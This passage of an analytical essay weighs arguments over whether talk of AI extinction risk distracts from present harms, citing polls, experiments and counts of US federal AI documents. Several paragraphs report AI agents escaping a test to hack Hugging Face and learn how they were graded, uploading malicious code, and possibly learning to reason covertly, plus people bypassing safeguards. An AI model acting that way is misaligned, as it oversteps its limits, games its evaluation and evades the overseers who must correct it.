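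They find the last step unconvincing because society can work on both problems at once. Working out which human failings matter most may even require studying takeover scenarios. They also doubt that frailty is always involved. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together, or AI systems might do part of the research. A defender could answer that delegating research carelessly is itself a frailty. But if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty doesn't tell anyone what to change.

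They also worry that people may not be able to overcome their own limits in time. Humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence. It is discouraging that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the risk that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so its assessment is not neutral, though readers can check the reasoning. The assessment also applies only partly to the May essay. Swoboda and colleagues built the argument they assess from interviews and opinion pieces and did not attribute it to anyone in particular. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made a weaker claim. They wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, which is compatible with working on both extreme risks and other risks.

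Events in 2026 provided examples of both dangers. Anthropic reported in September that people had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development, and had often succeeded. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) also carried out attacks that nobody had ordered. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

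Many security specialists blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, which is human frailty in the sense Swoboda and colleagues describe. Careless security explains why the agents could attack another company, but not why they did so without instructions. Misuse came first, as the May essay predicted, but agents acting against their developers' wishes followed within about three years.

### Who gains from the warnings

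In the May essay, Lazar and colleagues wrote that history suggests the greatest risk from a technology comes from people who use their control of it to gain wealth and power. They argued that the AI executives who had signed the extinction statement were in the best position to do this, and that the rules the executives proposed would strengthen that position. They compared the executives to Prometheus, who brought humans fire in Greek myth, but said the executives wanted to profit from the fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

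The podcast host replied that Hinton, Bengio and Russell had little to gain. They were calling for limits on the field they had devoted their careers to, and Hinton had left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely. Announcing that a product might kill everyone would also be a strange way for a chief executive to sell it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about the risk in his doctoral dissertation, long before there was anything to sell.

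This is good evidence of sincerity, but the essay's warning was about industry leaders, not academics, and it does not depend on anyone lying. If governments required a license to train powerful models, a large company with lawyers and a safety department could get one much more easily than a newcomer, even if everyone who had asked for the rule was honestly afraid.

The Center for AI Safety, which gathered the signatures in 2023, has since made much the same accusation. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories include Marcus and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute. The center wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a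 Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined the coalition, but its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*, describes the center as leading it and counts more than 1,000 signatories.

Amodei had signed the center's statement in 2023. An organization that existed to serve the AI companies would be unlikely to have attacked one of them just before a share sale that raised more than $81 billion. So people who fear extinction can distrust the industry as much as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan did. This does not exonerate the companies, and if anything the warning about their power now has wider support.

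### Is there a democratic majority?

Lazar and colleagues thought the future of AI was within people's collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They wanted to ask whether "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all" existed anywhere.

There does not seem to be one in the United States. More than half of voters in an October 2026 study opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

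Americans are less hostile to AI in general. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm, which is also the greater danger according to the May essay.

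These polls cover only one country, and someone who objects to companies building superintelligence might accept a government project. But the question has turned out to be useful, because company leaders are now proposing limits among themselves on a technology that most American voters may not want them to build.

### From new institutions to resilience

Lazar and colleagues wanted to build institutions rather than alarm the public. These institutions would reduce existing risks and better prepare society for new ones, but the reply did not describe any of them in detail. Lazar and colleagues also endorsed the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against a serious danger before there is proof of harm. They wanted to give more influence to groups that had long warned about AI but were missing from the list of famous signatories.

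Narayanan and Kapoor filled in much of this in April 2025 under the name of resilience, with measures for society to take before a shock. Many of these would help whatever happens with AI, such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and setting up early warning systems. Others are risky. Releasing powerful models openly would prevent a few companies from controlling them and give defenders better tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommended doing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

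They had also become more skeptical of precaution. The May essay had said that building the right institutions "definitely means applying the precautionary principle". Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that precaution suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to identify before people use a system. Lazar and Howard did not co-write the later essay, so they may not have changed their views.

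In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow economic effects but argued that its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They answered him in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They allowed that such measures are sometimes justified. But they argued that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would gain a few months at most, and that this time should be used by governments to prepare. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully, or help hospitals, schools and power grids find their security holes.

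Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that this had not happened because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at. The president, by contrast, can restrict a few companies by executive action. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because it relies on governments becoming good at something they have so far neglected.

The attack on Hugging Face led them to revise some of their views. In September 2026 they argued that alignment alone could not prevent such incidents and that companies would do more good by spending additional money on control. Control means limiting what an AI system can do even if its alignment fails, for instance by isolating it, monitoring it and having people oversee it. They also wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction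 event?* (2026) summarized their approach as four layers of protection: alignment, control, the use of AI to defend against AI attacks, and resilience.

They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, which is also the main gap in the March essay's product safety approach. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. In 2025 they had written that advances in finding software flaws tend to favor defenders, but they now thought it plausible that AI agents would tip the balance toward attackers.

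They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against each one. Some critics think this underestimates the problem. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response to the researchers' work, says their view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and treats progress on alignment as extremely urgent.

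Kapoor and Narayanan still expect dangerous abilities to develop gradually enough for people to notice them. They cite the OpenAI agents, which attracted wide attention when they were far from causing serious harm and still bad at hiding their traces. Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly as they improve. If the researchers are right, later failures will be harder to notice and leave less time to respond.

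## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the distraction claim several times in their March essay in AI Snake Oil, writing that the pause letter "distracts from the real issues and makes it harder to address them". They thought a pause would feel good and let politicians avoid harder questions, such as whether to tax AI companies, and that the letter helped the companies it was supposed to restrain. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* quoted Narayanan's tweet about people using valid long-term concerns as a diversion. It also quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, who called the letter "essentially misdirection".

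These complaints combine several claims, and each could be true without the others:

- People who hear that AI might cause extinction worry less about lost jobs, discrimination or false information.
- Journalists cover extinction instead of present harms.
- Lawmakers neglect present harms. Sarah Myers West took this view of the pause letter in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying it distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".
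- Funders and researchers move their money and time to existential risk.
- Companies use the subject to get the rules they want. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists some of the ways critics think this works. A company can call for regulation of extremely powerful AI while its ordinary products escape, and it can avoid awkward questions about copyright and surveillance.

### Finite attention

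Most critics in 2023 didn't explain how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, did so in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on one subject at a time. They argued that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from problems such as cybersecurity, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers.

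The Princeton researchers also expected laws written with superintelligence in mind to work badly for other problems. For example, limiting the open release of models might help against rogue AI, but it could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies.

Talk of extinction does not necessarily draw attention from present harms. Richards and colleagues themselves allowed that talk of rogue AI could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, in which case the total amount of attention is not fixed. Suppose extinction goes from none of a government's work on AI to a fifth of it. If the government's total work on AI grows by 25%, present harms get as much as before, because four-fifths of 125% is 100%. If the total grows by less than that, present harms get less.

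Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms only if it displaces discussion of other AI problems, rather than unrelated business such as transport or taxes, and doesn't bring in enough new attention to make up for the loss. It is hard to tell whether this happened by comparing 2022 with 2023, because ChatGPT was also increasing interest in nearly everything about AI.

### Experiments on public concern

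The claim about ordinary people is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to match the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they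 would be if they happened.

The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
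| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42 drop in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. After correction, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the last experiment, in June, which had more participants, each of whom rated every outcome. People in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

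The title of the paper is a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present problems. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading about extinction for years. Respondents can rate every danger as serious on these scales, whereas a legislature with time for one bill has to choose among them.

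### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

A few months after the extinction statement, Grunewald (2023), whose data Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory. He works in AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. He considered each piece of his evidence weak by itself.

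Some of the evidence came from Google searches since January 2022, which Grunewald used to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number usually varies), searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

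Reading these as cause and effect assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald said was not accurate. For instance, a major copyright lawsuit in a quiet month for extinction news would make it look as though one subject had suppressed interest in the other. Searches about copyright were higher after existential risk became prominent than before, so attention to existential risk can at most have slowed their rise.

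People known for their work on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Narayanan was one of three whose follower counts jumped.

Funding for work on present harms showed no decline either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so it was too early to see much of an effect. Nobody knows how much they would have given without the extinction statement.

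### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues drew on this evidence when they examined what they call the Distraction Argument. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
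4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

Another premise of the argument is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the year before. But they thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT's success had caused both the investment and the fear. They also found little evidence that AI companies mostly talk about future risks. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries, usually while playing down the dangers. Warning about extinction would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened politicians might regulate more.

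Their main legislative example was California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They concluded that the claims behind the Distraction Argument are "largely unsupported", but conceded that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time cleaning training data, which might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

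It is fair to criticize people who stated the claim as fact without support, but the lack of support doesn't make the claim false. The evidence against it, which includes Grunewald's data and one governor's decisions, is also thin. Listing four effects also makes it seem that the argument needs all of them. If companies had steered a single important law toward future systems, that would be a distraction even if investment and public opinion had not changed.

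### What governments discuss

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) gave the reply that holds up best against this evidence. Their paper, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reviews research on people's tendency to see human qualities in AI, which may make stories about rogue AI more vivid. They accepted that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals. But the experiments leave open what happens to "institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise, and regulatory attention", because a government can neglect a problem that most of its citizens worry about.

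For the other side of the dispute, they cited *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), in which Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues described a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks. The paper blamed the gap partly on the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's talks on AI, which it said had prioritized catastrophic risks. It reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms of AI into 14 categories, which is good evidence that academics had documented many harms. But it argued for the visibility gap in its introduction without measuring how much time the summit or the G7 spent on each risk.

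The UK summit of November 2023 is still the best example of governments being distracted from present harms. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused the summit on misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Its *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* put threats to global safety from misuse first among the discussions of risk, and Grunewald counted three of the four roundtables on risk as related to existential risk.

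More than 100 organizations and experts protested to the prime minister about the AI summit, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). In their letter, which UNI Global Union also signed, they called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers and said it had marginalized the workers and communities that AI affects most.

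The organizers had answered this in advance by saying that they did not mean to minimize wider social risks, which the OECD, the Council of Europe and others were already working on. Grunewald found this reasonable, arguing that an environmental summit would also discuss climate change before littering. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, delegates did discuss AI's effects on society, but they singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

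The emphasis didn't last. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* describes separate programs on public services and the future of work at that later summit. Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One summit did give present harms less attention, but nobody has shown that governments did less about them afterwards.

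Much less is known about the press. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues thought English-language news coverage had amplified the fear of catastrophe in 2023. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from many countries, found that earlier research on news coverage had not dealt with AI risks. Journalists have also exposed many of the harms that algorithms cause, so the same newspapers could be amplifying fear of catastrophe and exposing these harms.

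### The dispute in 2026

The argument returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether they were sincere. Either way, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

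Yet that opposition had grown during more than three years of warnings about extinction, which suggests that the warnings had not stopped people from caring about other problems. Lennard also mentioned that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the executives' statements, which does not fit well with the theory that such warnings attract investors. Her point about what companies would rather discuss is stronger, but testing it would require comparing their public warnings with what their lobbyists ask for in private.

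### Laws and bills

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, provide the most detailed count of the AI risks American lawmakers and officials have written about. They recorded which of 24 risks were mentioned in each of 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. The last column below is the share of those mentions that came with detailed measures instead of a few sentences.

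| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of all documents | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
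| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 5% |

Federal documents therefore cover both present and catastrophic harms, but only 38 mention rogue AI, so it is unlikely to have displaced much discussion of other harms. Security, which Narayanan and Kapoor had named as the pressing risk instead of loss of control, is by far the most frequently mentioned.

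A defender of the distraction claim could answer that dangerous capabilities and mass harm each appear in more documents than discrimination does. Those categories include disasters people might cause with AI, which the extinction statement also covers.

Of the March essay's fears, those about workers have received the least attention. Few documents deal with inequality, worse jobs or the concentration of power, and those that do rarely go into detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers avoid these subjects because they are about who gets what, which makes agreement difficult. Agreement would have been difficult even without any talk of extinction.

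The count has several weaknesses as a test of distraction. It combines the years before and after the 2023 statements, so it can't show whether anything changed. It treats a bill that never passed the same as a law, and it leaves out bills from the past year. It also omits general laws on employment and discrimination that apply to AI without mentioning it. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. MIT, whose researchers ran the underlying project, warns that such models tend to mark a risk as covered when a document only uses the language of governance.

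A smaller comparison, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scored how strongly 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments address 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The instruments left economic and social risks, including present harms to workers, almost entirely unaddressed. The strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models came from companies' own voluntary policies, so few of the rules on catastrophic risks could be enforced.
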